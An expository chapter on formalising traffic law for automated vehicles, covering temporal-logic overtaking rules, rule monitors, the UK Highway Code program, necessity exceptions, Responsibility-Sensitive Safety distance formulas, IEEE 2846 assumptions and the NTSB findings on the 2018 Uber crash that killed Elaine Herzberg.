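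To guarantee that a vehicle obeys traffic law, engineers check its possible behaviour against the law before it goes on the road. The same method works well for a level-crossing barrier, which can do only a few things. A vehicle on a public street will meet situations that nobody foresaw, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

A vehicle that reasons with the law can handle new combinations of familiar facts. For example, it could work out that an officer's signal overrides the duty to keep right. But it can't recognise that a case calls for a new exception, or decide what counts as an emergency, unless a programmer has specified how. Court decisions offer limited help because they are few and depend on the details of each case.

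Training a vehicle on examples avoids the need to spell out every rule. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, object that collisions are too rare for any set of examples to cover them all. They also argue that a trained system picks up behaviour without the reasons for it, and so can't justify its decisions after a crash. This last point is weaker now that language models can give reasons in words, although those reasons may have little to do with what determined the steering. A company that trains its vehicle still needs a precise statement of the law to test it against, so somebody has to formalise the rules either way.

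### An overtaking rule, step by step

German law allows a driver to overtake only when driving substantially faster than the vehicle being passed. Esterle and colleagues formalised this rule and several others for dual carriageways. Following earlier work by Albert Rizaldi and others, they distinguished concretisation, which gives each term a measurable meaning, from codification, which joins the terms in logic.

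A formal rule needs a number for "substantially higher," but the traffic code doesn't give one. A German court had set the minimum speed advantage for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for cars too.

"Overtake" is harder to formalise because neither the German code nor the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind it, defines the word. Rizaldi and Althoff, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, needed a definition because the convention requires drivers to use the rightmost lane except when overtaking, so the definition determines how long that exception lasts. In their definition, overtaking begins when a corner of the car first touches the lane divider while another vehicle is ahead. It ends when the car is entirely back in its original lane and the other vehicle is behind it.

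On this definition, a driver who passes a truck and then stays in the left lane has not overtaken it. German courts, however, treat passing alone as overtaking, and Esterle and colleagues followed the courts. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) formalises the Chinese rule, which includes the return. The driver must signal the return and may make it only once there is a safe gap. Because these formalisations define overtaking differently, a check written for one country may misjudge drivers in another.

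Once the terms are fixed, the rule can go into temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With the labels slightly simplified, the version by Esterle and colleagues is:

□( (behind ∧ ○(behind U (left U in-front))) ⇒ (faster U in-front) )

The words are labels that software assigns to each moment of a drive. "Behind", "left" and "in-front" describe where the car is relative to the truck, and "faster" is true when the car has a speed advantage of at least 10 km/h. The symbols mean:

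- □: always, at every moment of the drive
- ∧: and
- ○: at the next moment
- U: until. "A U B" means that B eventually becomes true and that A holds at every moment before then
- ⇒: if the part on the left is true, the part on the right must be true as well

The part before the arrow describes a car that stays behind the truck until it is on the truck's left, then stays on the left until it is in front. The part after the arrow requires the car to keep its speed advantage until it is in front. Other rules also use ¬ for "not" and ◇ for "eventually".

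### Checking a recorded drive

Software checks a recording by working out the labels for each moment and passing them to a monitor, which reports whether the drive has violated the formula. The table shows three invented drives past a truck.

| Second | Position of car | Drive A: speed advantage (km/h) | Drive B | Drive C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | behind | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | behind | 14 | 14 | 14 |
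| 10 | left | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | left | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| 20 | in front | 15 | 12 | 15 |

Drive A complies. Drive B breaks the rule, because the advantage drops to 8 km/h while the car is alongside the truck.

The monitor reports a violation in drive C, though few people would see anything wrong with the driving. The driver follows the truck at the truck's speed, then accelerates and passes it 15 km/h faster. At second 0 the car is already behind the truck and about to pass it, so the formula requires a speed advantage from that moment. Unless "behind" covers only a short stretch of road, the formula will flag any driver who waits behind a truck before overtaking. Changing the first part to "behind ∧ ○(left U in-front)" would fix this, since the duty would then begin at the last moment before the car draws alongside.

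The formula is grammatical and looks reasonable, and the fault appears only when someone tests it on a drive. Esterle and colleagues also found errors in their definitions by replaying recorded traffic, and they suggest that a violation rate near 100% probably indicates a faulty formula rather than bad driving.

Rizaldi and Althoff wanted more certainty that the checking was correct, so they used Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They aimed to prove for each rule that its checking procedure returns "true" exactly when the recorded drive satisfies the formula. Such a proof rules out errors in checking a drive against the formula. It can't show that the formula matches the law, so it wouldn't catch the mistake in drive C.

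Their purpose was to settle liability. They argue that if a vehicle provably followed every traffic rule, nobody could hold it responsible for a collision. But in the Netherlands, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for a pedestrian's injuries even when the driver broke no rule, unless the crash was due to force majeure, which Dutch courts seldom accept.

### How often people break the formalised rules

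Esterle and colleagues applied their formulas to recordings of human drivers merging on a German road and a Chinese highway. About 1% of vehicles in the German recordings broke the zip-merging rule, as did more than 2% in the Chinese recordings. Drivers followed the vehicle in front too closely about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. In both countries, about a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind.

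These figures depend heavily on how the researchers counted. Unsafe lane changes make up a quarter of all lane changes but almost none of total driving time, because a lane change takes only a moment. Esterle and colleagues also found many more violations of the safe-distance rule than an earlier study had, because they added one second of reaction time to the required distance. And they judged the Chinese drivers by German rules. Those drivers overtook with too small a speed advantage much more often than the Germans did, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was different laws, habits or traffic.

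Even so, an automated vehicle that followed these formulas strictly would drive differently from many of the people around it, because it would wait for a gap that one in four drivers don't wait for.

### How much of a code can be formalised

Esterle and colleagues produced a set of six formulas. They left codifying the keep-right rule, which has many exceptions, and the right of way to later work. They also excluded traffic signs, indicators, poor visibility and every rule involving pedestrians or cyclists, so the set does not cover a pedestrian waiting at an unmarked corner.

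Collenette and colleagues went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and wrote a program of 313 rules that an automated vehicle can consult as it drives. Comparing the two totals doesn't show how much of the Code the program covers, because they had to split some rules into several and leave others out. Rule 94, for instance, warns drivers against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility, which hardly applies to an automated vehicle.

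The vehicle sends the program its assessment of the situation and its planned actions, and the program returns a list of actions, each marked "must" if the duty has legal force or "should" if it is only advice. The vehicle then decides what to do. The choice is fairly simple when a "must" conflicts with a "should", but the program doesn't check for conflicts.

Rule 226, for example, requires drivers to use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, which generally means that they can't see more than 100 metres. In the program, headlights must be on and fog lights should be on if the vehicle believes "visibility seriously reduced". The logic is exact, but the vehicle's perception software still has to decide when visibility is seriously reduced. A count of formalised rules can therefore make a code look more settled than it is. The legal duty to be considerate raises the same problem,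 and Collenette and colleagues list it among the instructions that would be hard for a vehicle to carry out.

A vehicle can also alarm people around it while following the code exactly. Rule 113 allows drivers to leave their headlights off at night on a lit street, but Collenette and colleagues expect other road users to find that worrying, so they would let the vehicle do more than the rules require.

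Collenette and colleagues propose that authorities use the program as a virtual driving test, comparing what the vehicle does in simulation with what the rules recommend. The manufacturer would not have to reveal its source code, but the authorities would have to trust the vehicle to report its beliefs accurately. They note that Volkswagen built cars that behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road.

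### Language models as translators

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and each country has its own traffic code, so some researchers now use language models for the job. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, includes TR2MTL, which uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic, a temporal logic that can also express time limits such as "within three seconds". Another system in the survey, by Cai and colleagues, retrieves the relevant regulations and, without turning them into formulas, has a language model reason about them while choosing what the vehicle should do.

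When a model translates a traffic law into a formula ahead of time, a lawyer and an engineer can read the formula, run it on recorded drives and correct mistakes before any vehicle uses it. Nobody has time to do this if the model interprets the law during the drive, and it may read the same rule differently at the next intersection.

A good way to check a translation is to run it on drives that lawyers have already judged and count how often the verdicts differ. Comparing it symbol by symbol with a published formula makes less sense, because the published formula may be wrong. A language model could easily produce the overtaking formula above, including the fault that catches drive C, and its output would count as perfect, while a repaired formula would count as an error.

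If a language model translated 95% of the Highway Code's 307 rules correctly, about 15 would still be wrong, and somebody would have to review all 307 to find them. The model also can't settle what the legislators left open. If the law gives no figure for "substantially higher", the model can supply a plausible one, but that figure would have no more authority than the engineer's.

### When the law excuses a violation

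D'Amato and colleagues argued in 2022 that an automated vehicle should obey a well-formalised traffic code except where breaking a rule is necessary to avoid a collision. One of them, Christian Gerdes, had earlier suggested with Thornton that a vehicle might weigh traffic rules against other goals, as human drivers do. In the 2022 article, he and his colleagues call that approach tempting but say it overlooks how much guidance the law gives outside the traffic code.

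Much of this guidance comes from the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. American drivers owe it to everyone on the road, whatever the specific rules require. Courts have also relaxed some of those rules. A Texas court held that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. This partly answers Patrick Lin's example of the vehicle that waits for ever behind a branch, but the court was interpreting the duty to stay in one lane and did not address double yellow lines.

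Drivers can also plead necessity. A California judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". In Florida, the defendant must have faced a real and imminent danger that he did not intentionally cause, had no reasonable way to avoid it except by breaking the law, and prevented more harm than he caused.

From this, D'Amato and colleagues derive principles for an automated driving system. In substance:

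- It must maintain its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach the duty to one person in order to help another.
- It may set aside a traffic rule when this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful path would do so, obeying would cause greater harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else.
- Otherwise it must obey every explicit rule. Where a rule calls for judgement, it may choose the reading that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable.

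To put this into a planner, engineers define zones around the vehicle. The outermost concerns ride comfort. The next is the duty-of-care zone, which marks the smallest distance from another road user that still counts as reasonable care. The innermost is the collision zone, which is the vehicle's outline plus a margin for sensor error. If the planner predicts that someone will enter the duty-of-care zone but not the collision zone, the vehicle must restore the distance without breaking a traffic rule. The vehicle may break a rule only if the planner predicts that someone will enter the collision zone, and also predicts that the vehicle will be driving lawfully again or have reached a safe state by the end of the manoeuvre.

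Under these principles, a vehicle may cross the centre line to pass a double-parked van if the local code allows drivers to cross it to avoid an obstruction. If the code bans crossing outright, the vehicle has to wait, as it would under the fourth law that Gerdes and Thornton considered. D'Amato and colleagues accept that this will reduce mobility. They say a developer who thinks a rule is pointless should take it up with the regulator, because otherwise programmers would choose which laws to follow.

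The necessity defence does not fit this use perfectly. It normally excuses a person after a judge or jury has looked at what happened, whereas programming it into a fleet excuses every vehicle in advance, based on the vehicle's own prediction that a crash is imminent. This is easiest to accept when a false alarm would only make the vehicle cross a line needlessly on an empty road, and the ban on endangering anyone else keeps most cases close to that.

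### The case for wider discretion

Reed and colleagues would give automated vehicles more latitude. They point out that human drivers use discretion all the time and that the law relies on it, through phrases such as "due care". Requiring a vehicle to comply strictly might therefore make the roads less safe. According to Reed and colleagues, the fourth recommendation of a 2020 expert report to the European Commission was to consider carefully when automated vehicles might be allowed not to follow every traffic rule.

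The Law Commission of England and Wales had already consulted the public on three scenarios: mounting the kerb, exceeding the speed limit, and edging forward through pedestrians. The consultation drew 178 responses. Reed and colleagues analysed the published responses from organisations on the first two scenarios.

Whether respondents would allow an automated vehicle to mount the kerb depended on the reason. Most would allow it as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, although the Highway Code advises human drivers against this. Only about a third would allow it to keep traffic flowing. A minority would never allow it, because children, older people and people with disabilities might not get out of the way in time.

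No respondents wanted vehicles to go much faster than the speed limit. Some would let a vehicle exceed it for five or ten seconds at most, to finish overtaking before oncoming traffic arrived. Others would let it exceed the limit to keep up with surrounding traffic, so that frustrated drivers would not try to pass it dangerously. Opponents replied that a vehicle that needs to speed to finish overtaking should not have started. They also feared that any tolerance would become the real speed limit.

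Reed and colleagues conclude from this disagreement that more rules won't solve the problem. They want governments to define an "ethical goal function" after public deliberation. The function would be a mathematical score that approximates what a society values, and the vehicle would choose the action with the best score. It could take account of how an event unfolds and who is involved, as well as the outcome. It could also differ between regions, and legislators could update it. Reed and colleagues warn that if governments don't provide one, manufacturers will decide for themselves.

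That warning has largely come true. No legislature has given Waymo a goal function, so the company decides how its driverless taxis trade delay against risk wherever the law leaves room. But the taxis already carry the public in mixed traffic, which Reed and colleagues predicted would remain unrealistic for automated vehicles without such a function or a complete overhaul of traffic rules.

The proposal also postpones choosing the numbers, which is the hard part. Reed and colleagues describe a framework that society would fill in, and the 178 responses give little reason to expect agreement on the numbers. A goal function needs a number for "frightening a pedestrian", just as a formula needs one for "substantially higher", and it needs numbers for all such considerations at once.

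### The same street under both views

D'Amato and colleagues test their principles on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. A pedestrian suddenly steps in front of an automated vehicle that can't stop in time. If the oncoming lane is empty, the vehicle should cross the line, go round her and return. Reed and colleagues would surely agree, since breaking the rule does almost no harm and may save her life.

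Now suppose a car is coming the other way and, to use invented figures, braking in lane means the vehicle will certainly hit the pedestrian, while swerving carries a 10% chance of hitting the oncoming car and no risk to her. Under D'Amato and colleagues' principles, the vehicle brakes and stays in its lane if swerving would bring the oncoming car inside its duty-of-care zone. With a goal function that adds up expected harm, it swerves unless hitting the car would be more than ten times as bad as hitting the pedestrian.

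The second answer may well save more people, but it requires the vehicle to estimate the odds and severity of two crashes within a fraction of a second. D'Amato and colleagues say that nobody can predict crash outcomes that well. Their own rule depends only on a distance, and the people in the oncoming car can rely on it. Its drawback is that the vehicle will not impose even a small risk on them to spare the pedestrian a large one.

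The two views also differ in more ordinary situations. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind an automated vehicle on a narrow British street, and the vehicle can let it through only by putting two wheels on the pavement. British law generally forbids driving on the pavement, with a defence for saving life or a similar emergency. D'Amato and colleagues' exception for necessity doesn't apply, because no collision is imminent. The vehicle could move only if its programmers read the statutory defence as covering the case, and the Law Commission found very little case law to guide them. On Reed and colleagues' approach, the vehicle would compare the risk to people on the pavement with the ambulance's delay. Here their approach is closer to what most people would want a driver to do. But legislators could get the same result by writing an explicit exception for ambulances that everyone could read,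 allowing vehicles onto the pavement only at walking pace and when it is clear.

### What tolerated violations cost pedestrians

The strictest respondents to the Law Commission had a point about small tolerances for speeding. If a car braking from 50 km/h stops just short of a child, the same car braking equally hard from the same spot at 55 km/h will still be moving at about 23 km/h when it reaches her (√(55² − 50²) ≈ 23). A driver who speeds adds this risk for one journey, but an operator that programs the same tolerance adds it on every street where its fleet is allowed to use the tolerance.

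Tolerances also weaken the public's control over how vehicles drive. D'Amato and colleagues note that if vehicles reliably obey the traffic code, changing the code changes how they drive. A council could then slow vehicles outside a school the same day it lowers the speed limit there, but if vehicles may weigh the limit against traffic flow, they will slow only as much as the weighting allows.

Reed and colleagues could answer that a well-designed goal function would forbid speeding near schools and give pedestrians' safety a high weight. It might protect them better than the present code, which lets a driver pass close to a crowded pavement at the speed limit. But that depends on who sets the weights. Pedestrians can't see these weights, so they would find it harder to complain about them than about a vehicle that ignores a kerb or a speed limit sign.

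The Law Commission's scenario of edging through pedestrians is harder for both sides. A vehicle that never edges forward may wait indefinitely in a crowd, while one that does uses the threat of contact to make people move. A goal function could permit this if the delay was long enough and the speed low enough. D'Amato and colleagues' principles appear to forbid it, because the planner may not deliberately bring anyone inside the duty-of-care zone. But the principles also let the planner assume that other people will act reasonably. If stepping aside counts as reasonable, the vehicle can predict that the crowd will part and drive on without planning any breach. The more often vehicles edge forward, the more people will learn to step aside, and programmers can eventually treat giving way to the vehicle as normal behaviour, even though the pedestrians had every right to be on the street.

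## Safe distances and assumptions about what people will do

A planner that must keep people out of a duty-of-care zone needs a size for that zone, and the right size depends on what those people might do next. The vehicle can't guard against everything others could physically do, but if it assumed that everyone would obey the law, it would hit people who didn't.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the best-known attempt to draw this line mathematically. All three were engineers at Mobileye, which develops automated driving technology.

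### Five rules and a definition of blame

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care that a computer can check. It starts from five rules that its designers regard as common sense. In substance:

1. Don't run into the vehicle in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on the right of way. A green light, for instance, doesn't entitle a driver to hit a car that is stuck in the junction.
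4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another one.

Under RSS, two vehicles are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both lengthways and sideways. Each must then make a "proper response", which depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If one car is closing on another from behind, it must brake. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, it must stop drifting. A road user who fails to make the proper response is responsible for any crash that follows.

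Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that a vehicle following these rules will never cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everyone followed them. They don't claim that the vehicle will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it.

They wanted a model because evidence from test mileage builds up slowly. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a vehicle is a thousand times safer than a human driver.

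### Working out a following distance

The first rule leads to a formula. Suppose that the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too. The symbols are:

- d: the smallest safe gap between the two cars
- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
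- a: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min: the least braking that the rear car commits itself to afterwards
- b_max: the hardest braking expected of the front car

During the response time the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. It needs a further (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) to stop. The front car stops in v_f²/(2·b_max). The gap has to cover the difference:

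d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, d is zero. Comparing where the cars stop is enough, because the model assumes that the rear car brakes more gently than the front one, so once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both cars have stopped.

If two cars are travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 7.4 m before it brakes and 30.0 m while braking, and the front car stops in 12.3 m. The safe gap is therefore about 25 m. The table gives the gap for some other braking assumptions.

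| Braking expected of the front car | Gap if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Gap if it brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 15 m |
| 10 m/s² | 28 m | 18 m |
| No limit, as if it could stop dead | 37 m | 27 m |

The gap shrinks from 25 m to 15 m only because someone has decided to assume that the rear car will brake harder in an emergency. The road and the cars' speeds are the same. The shorter gap relies on good tyres, a dry surface and the driver behind being able to brake as hard. Response time matters as much. If ρ is one second instead of half a second, the 25 m gap grows to 39 m.

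The rear car can follow the formula and still crash if its engineers underestimated how hard the front car would brake. Suppose they expected it to brake at 8 m/s², so the rear car keeps the 15 m gap. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, the rear car hits it at about 20 km/h.

The rear car can't determine how hard the front car can brake, so engineers can't derive the correct value of b_max mathematically. Raising the value protects people from rare hard braking but slows traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulation should set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of duties and permissions, says that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. The choice between 15 m and 25 m is an ethical choice about caution that depends on the same social judgment.

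### Pedestrians, seen and unseen

RSS applies the same method to pedestrians, with different numbers and with priorities that depend on the street. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, but on some other roads with a pavement, vehicles have priority and may assume that nobody will suddenly run out. A vehicle following RSS would therefore treat the woman at the kerb differently depending on how someone had classified her street.

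Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a delay of half a second and no more than 2 m/s² of acceleration or braking for a person standing in a residential street. The person could then move about 50 cm before stopping, so the vehicle must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. They give a distance of roughly 15 m for someone running at 10 km/h, although the same assumptions seem to yield only about 5 m.

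At a crossing with signals, a vehicle with a green light may approach at normal speed while a pedestrian waits at red. If she steps out while the vehicle is still a safe distance away, it must brake. If she steps out later and it hits her, the vehicle is not responsible under RSS.

Somebody hidden behind a parked van is harder to provide for. Suppose that a pedestrian could come into view 10 m ahead, and that the vehicle takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². To stop in time, its speed v must satisfy:

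0.5·v + v²/(2·6) ≤ 10

The vehicle can stop before reaching her only if it is travelling at about 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) or less. At 40 km/h it would still be moving at about 30 km/h when it reached her, and at 50 km/h, at about 45 km/h.

RSS doesn't impose this limit. Its fourth rule requires a vehicle to allow for hidden road users, but only for those moving at reasonable speeds, and the vehicle may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump into its path. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend such assumptions with the example of a junction where a building blocks the view. If a car had to allow for traffic approaching at any speed, it could never pull out.

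That argument is good for junctions but weaker for children behind parked cars. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h along 100 m of parked cars adds three seconds to the journey. A regulator who thought slowing down was worthwhile could keep the mathematics of RSS but change the assumption, requiring vehicles to expect a person to emerge at walking pace.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) addressed such assumptions in its standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022. An overview given shortly before publication defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022). Motorway drivers don't usually plan for the car in front to stop as abruptly as physically possible, and the standard lets an ADS make similar assumptions.

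It covers common situations, such as following another road user, meeting a person on a crosswalk, or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each one, it lists the properties of other people's movement that a safety model must take into account. If the automated vehicle is following another vehicle, the model must assume a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead. For a pedestrian on a crosswalk, who may be crossing against the signal, it must assume limits on her speed, her response time and how quickly she changes direction.

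The overview gives these limits as symbols, without numbers. IEEE also reviewed 30 technical documents for measured values, which vary widely. Pedestrians at a crosswalk without signals averaged 1.5 m/s, joggers in a laboratory reached 4.0 m/s, and the highest speed for a person running across a junction was 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of a champion sprinter. Someone 3 m from the vehicle's path would reach it in 2 seconds at the crosswalk speed, 0.75 seconds at the jogging speed and 0.24 seconds at the highest speed. With a half-second delay, the vehicle would have 1.5 seconds to brake at the crosswalk speed and no time at the highest speed.

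According to IEEE, regulators had set only two of these values by January 2022. A United Nations rule on automated lane keeping treated any need to brake at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency, and Germany allowed an ADS to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s².

Companies choose most of the other values themselves. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* offers ways to find values that suit a particular road and situation, and IEEE (2024) describes its intended users as ADS developers and others in the industry. This is practical, since no legislature will specify the running speed of pedestrians for every kind of street. But IEEE presents 2846 as a framework for acceptable risk, and whoever chooses the missing values also decides how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could apparently both meet the standard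 even if only one of them allowed for pedestrians who jog.

The crossing scenario in the overview concerns people in or near a crosswalk. IEEE cautions that its list of scenarios isn't exhaustive, and its working group has since completed an amendment that adds scenarios and types of road user. Engineers still have to remember to include pedestrians who cross elsewhere.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

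On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal fault. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

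| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
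| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't use her steady movement across the road to predict her path. It based the prediction on her latest classification instead, treating vehicles and bicycles as travelling along lanes and unknown objects as stationary.

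A correct classification might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movement if it recognised them as a pedestrian for long enough. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to react during that second, but the software didn't alert her when it began. If, after the delay, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software would only slow the car gradually and sound a warning. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

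The car had time to stop. At 71 km/h, a car that responds in half a second and then immediately brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 38 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.9 seconds without braking. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. After the crash, Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulated variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

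The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, which was playing a television programme. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety procedures, weak state oversight and Herzberg's crossing, which broke Arizona law and may have involved impairment by drugs. So the crash had several causes besides a bad assumption about pedestrians.

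That assumption was still indefensible, because a rule about where people should cross is poor evidence of where they will. Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and the operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. Jaywalking therefore occurred at a measurable rate, which would make it reasonably foreseeable under IEEE's later definition. Arizona's law required Herzberg to yield, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid her.

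A following-distance formula would not have corrected the mistake, because given a bicycle moving along the next lane, it would have calculated a safe gap to the side and let the car continue. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changed, to treat crossing anywhere as a possible goal for a pedestrian, and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

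### Testing the formula and the distances

Mathematicians can check whether the RSS formula does what its designers claim. Suppose the gap is safe at first. When it becomes unsafe, the rear car is still just far enough back for the proper response to stop it in time. The car keeps responding until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and once stopped, it may not move off while the situation is dangerous. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the rear car never hits the one in front.

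*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a version of this proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about software controlling moving machines. The proof confirms that the model has no collisions for movement along the lane. The method also turns the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and compares simulated cars with the model to find where they disagree. Checking the proof by computer rules out algebra mistakes, but it can't establish that drivers on a real road brake no harder than b_max, or that a car's software has correctly identified what is in front of the car.

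In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two simple safety indicators to the United Nations group that drafts rules for automated driving systems. The indicators were distance headway, which is the gap to the vehicle in front, and time-to-collision, which is that gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The data came from SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of ordinary American drivers, and included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

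The summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving. Each indicator's score is the probability that it shows a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1. Distance headway scored 0.883 and time-to-collision 0.832.

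One possible reason the cruder measure did better is that time-to-collision overlooks tailgating. Two cars travelling 5 m apart at the same speed will never collide if neither changes speed, so their time-to-collision is infinite, although most drivers would call the gap dangerous.

Both scores are good enough for regulators to use the indicators to monitor a fleet and learn from close calls without waiting for injuries. They don't justify treating every short gap as a sign of a coming crash. Suppose, with invented figures, that a threshold catches 80% of crashes but also flags 20% of normal driving, and that one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash. Only about one flagged stretch in 2,500 would end in a crash. The test also involved human drivers and simple indicators, so although it supports the general idea that distance matters, it provides little evidence about the particular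 distances that RSS prescribes.

### Harm without blame

A vehicle can satisfy RSS and still hurt people. When a pedestrian steps out too close to a vehicle with a green light, the model determines who is responsible, but she may still be hit. In another example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car follows another at a safe distance. The lead car swerves at the last moment around a car stopped in the lane, and the following car hits the stopped car. Under the model, no one is clearly responsible, because the following car was entitled to assume that the lead car was driving properly, and the lead car was not in the collision. Someone in the stopped car may still be badly hurt.

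The designers' fifth rule requires a vehicle to take evasive action when someone else behaves improperly, if it can do so without breaching its duties to anybody else. They argue that it is impossible to promise more than this. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), which presents a separate planning method, agrees that one vehicle can't ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour and accepts the aim of never causing a collision.

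That is a fair reply to anyone who demands zero crashes, but the formal version of the fifth rule has a gap because it defines an evasive manoeuvre as one that avoids the collision altogether. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 m in front of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, with no room to swerve. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle needs 23 m to stop, so no such manoeuvre exists. Braking would still reduce the impact speed from 50 km/h to about 22 km/h, which could save the pedestrian's life. Read literally, the fifth rule doesn't require this braking, and Uber's software had much the same gap in 2018.

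A sensible manufacturer would program the vehicle to brake anyway, and a regulator could add the duty in one sentence. A more serious problem is that the fifth rule takes effect only once a situation is dangerous. It does not require the vehicle to slow down beforehand for people who are likely to make mistakes, such as children outside a school or a crowd leaving a bar, whose safety depends more on the vehicle's approach speed than on who had priority.

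### Gaps that other drivers fill

Generous distances have a practical drawback, because other drivers move into them. A gap of 25 m has room for five parked cars. If a driver moves into the middle of it, the automated vehicle is left with about 10 m and has to drop back until it has 25 m again. This delays its passengers by only about one second. The delay grows if another driver takes the new gap, and after each such move the vehicle is too close to the car in front until it has dropped back.

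Under RSS, the driver who cuts in too closely is responsible. That won't deter many people, since Esterle and colleagues found that drivers often leave too little room when they change lanes. Pedestrians can also take advantage of cautious vehicles.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognize that an over-cautious vehicle would block traffic and confuse other drivers. They reject the rule that a careful driver must never make anyone else slow down, since a vehicle that obeyed it could hardly change lanes in dense traffic. They also note that an ADS usually responds faster than a person and can brake more effectively, so regulators could allow it a shorter gap. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to driver assistance, likewise promises agile driving that doesn't hold up traffic.

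Shortening the gap from 25 m to 15 m would probably discourage some drivers from cutting in. Those who still cut in would leave only about 5 m in front of the vehicle. The shorter gap is also safe only if the vehicle actually brakes at 6 m/s² when necessary, even with passengers on board and perhaps a human driver close behind who isn't expecting it.

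## Yielding and bargaining with pedestrians and drivers

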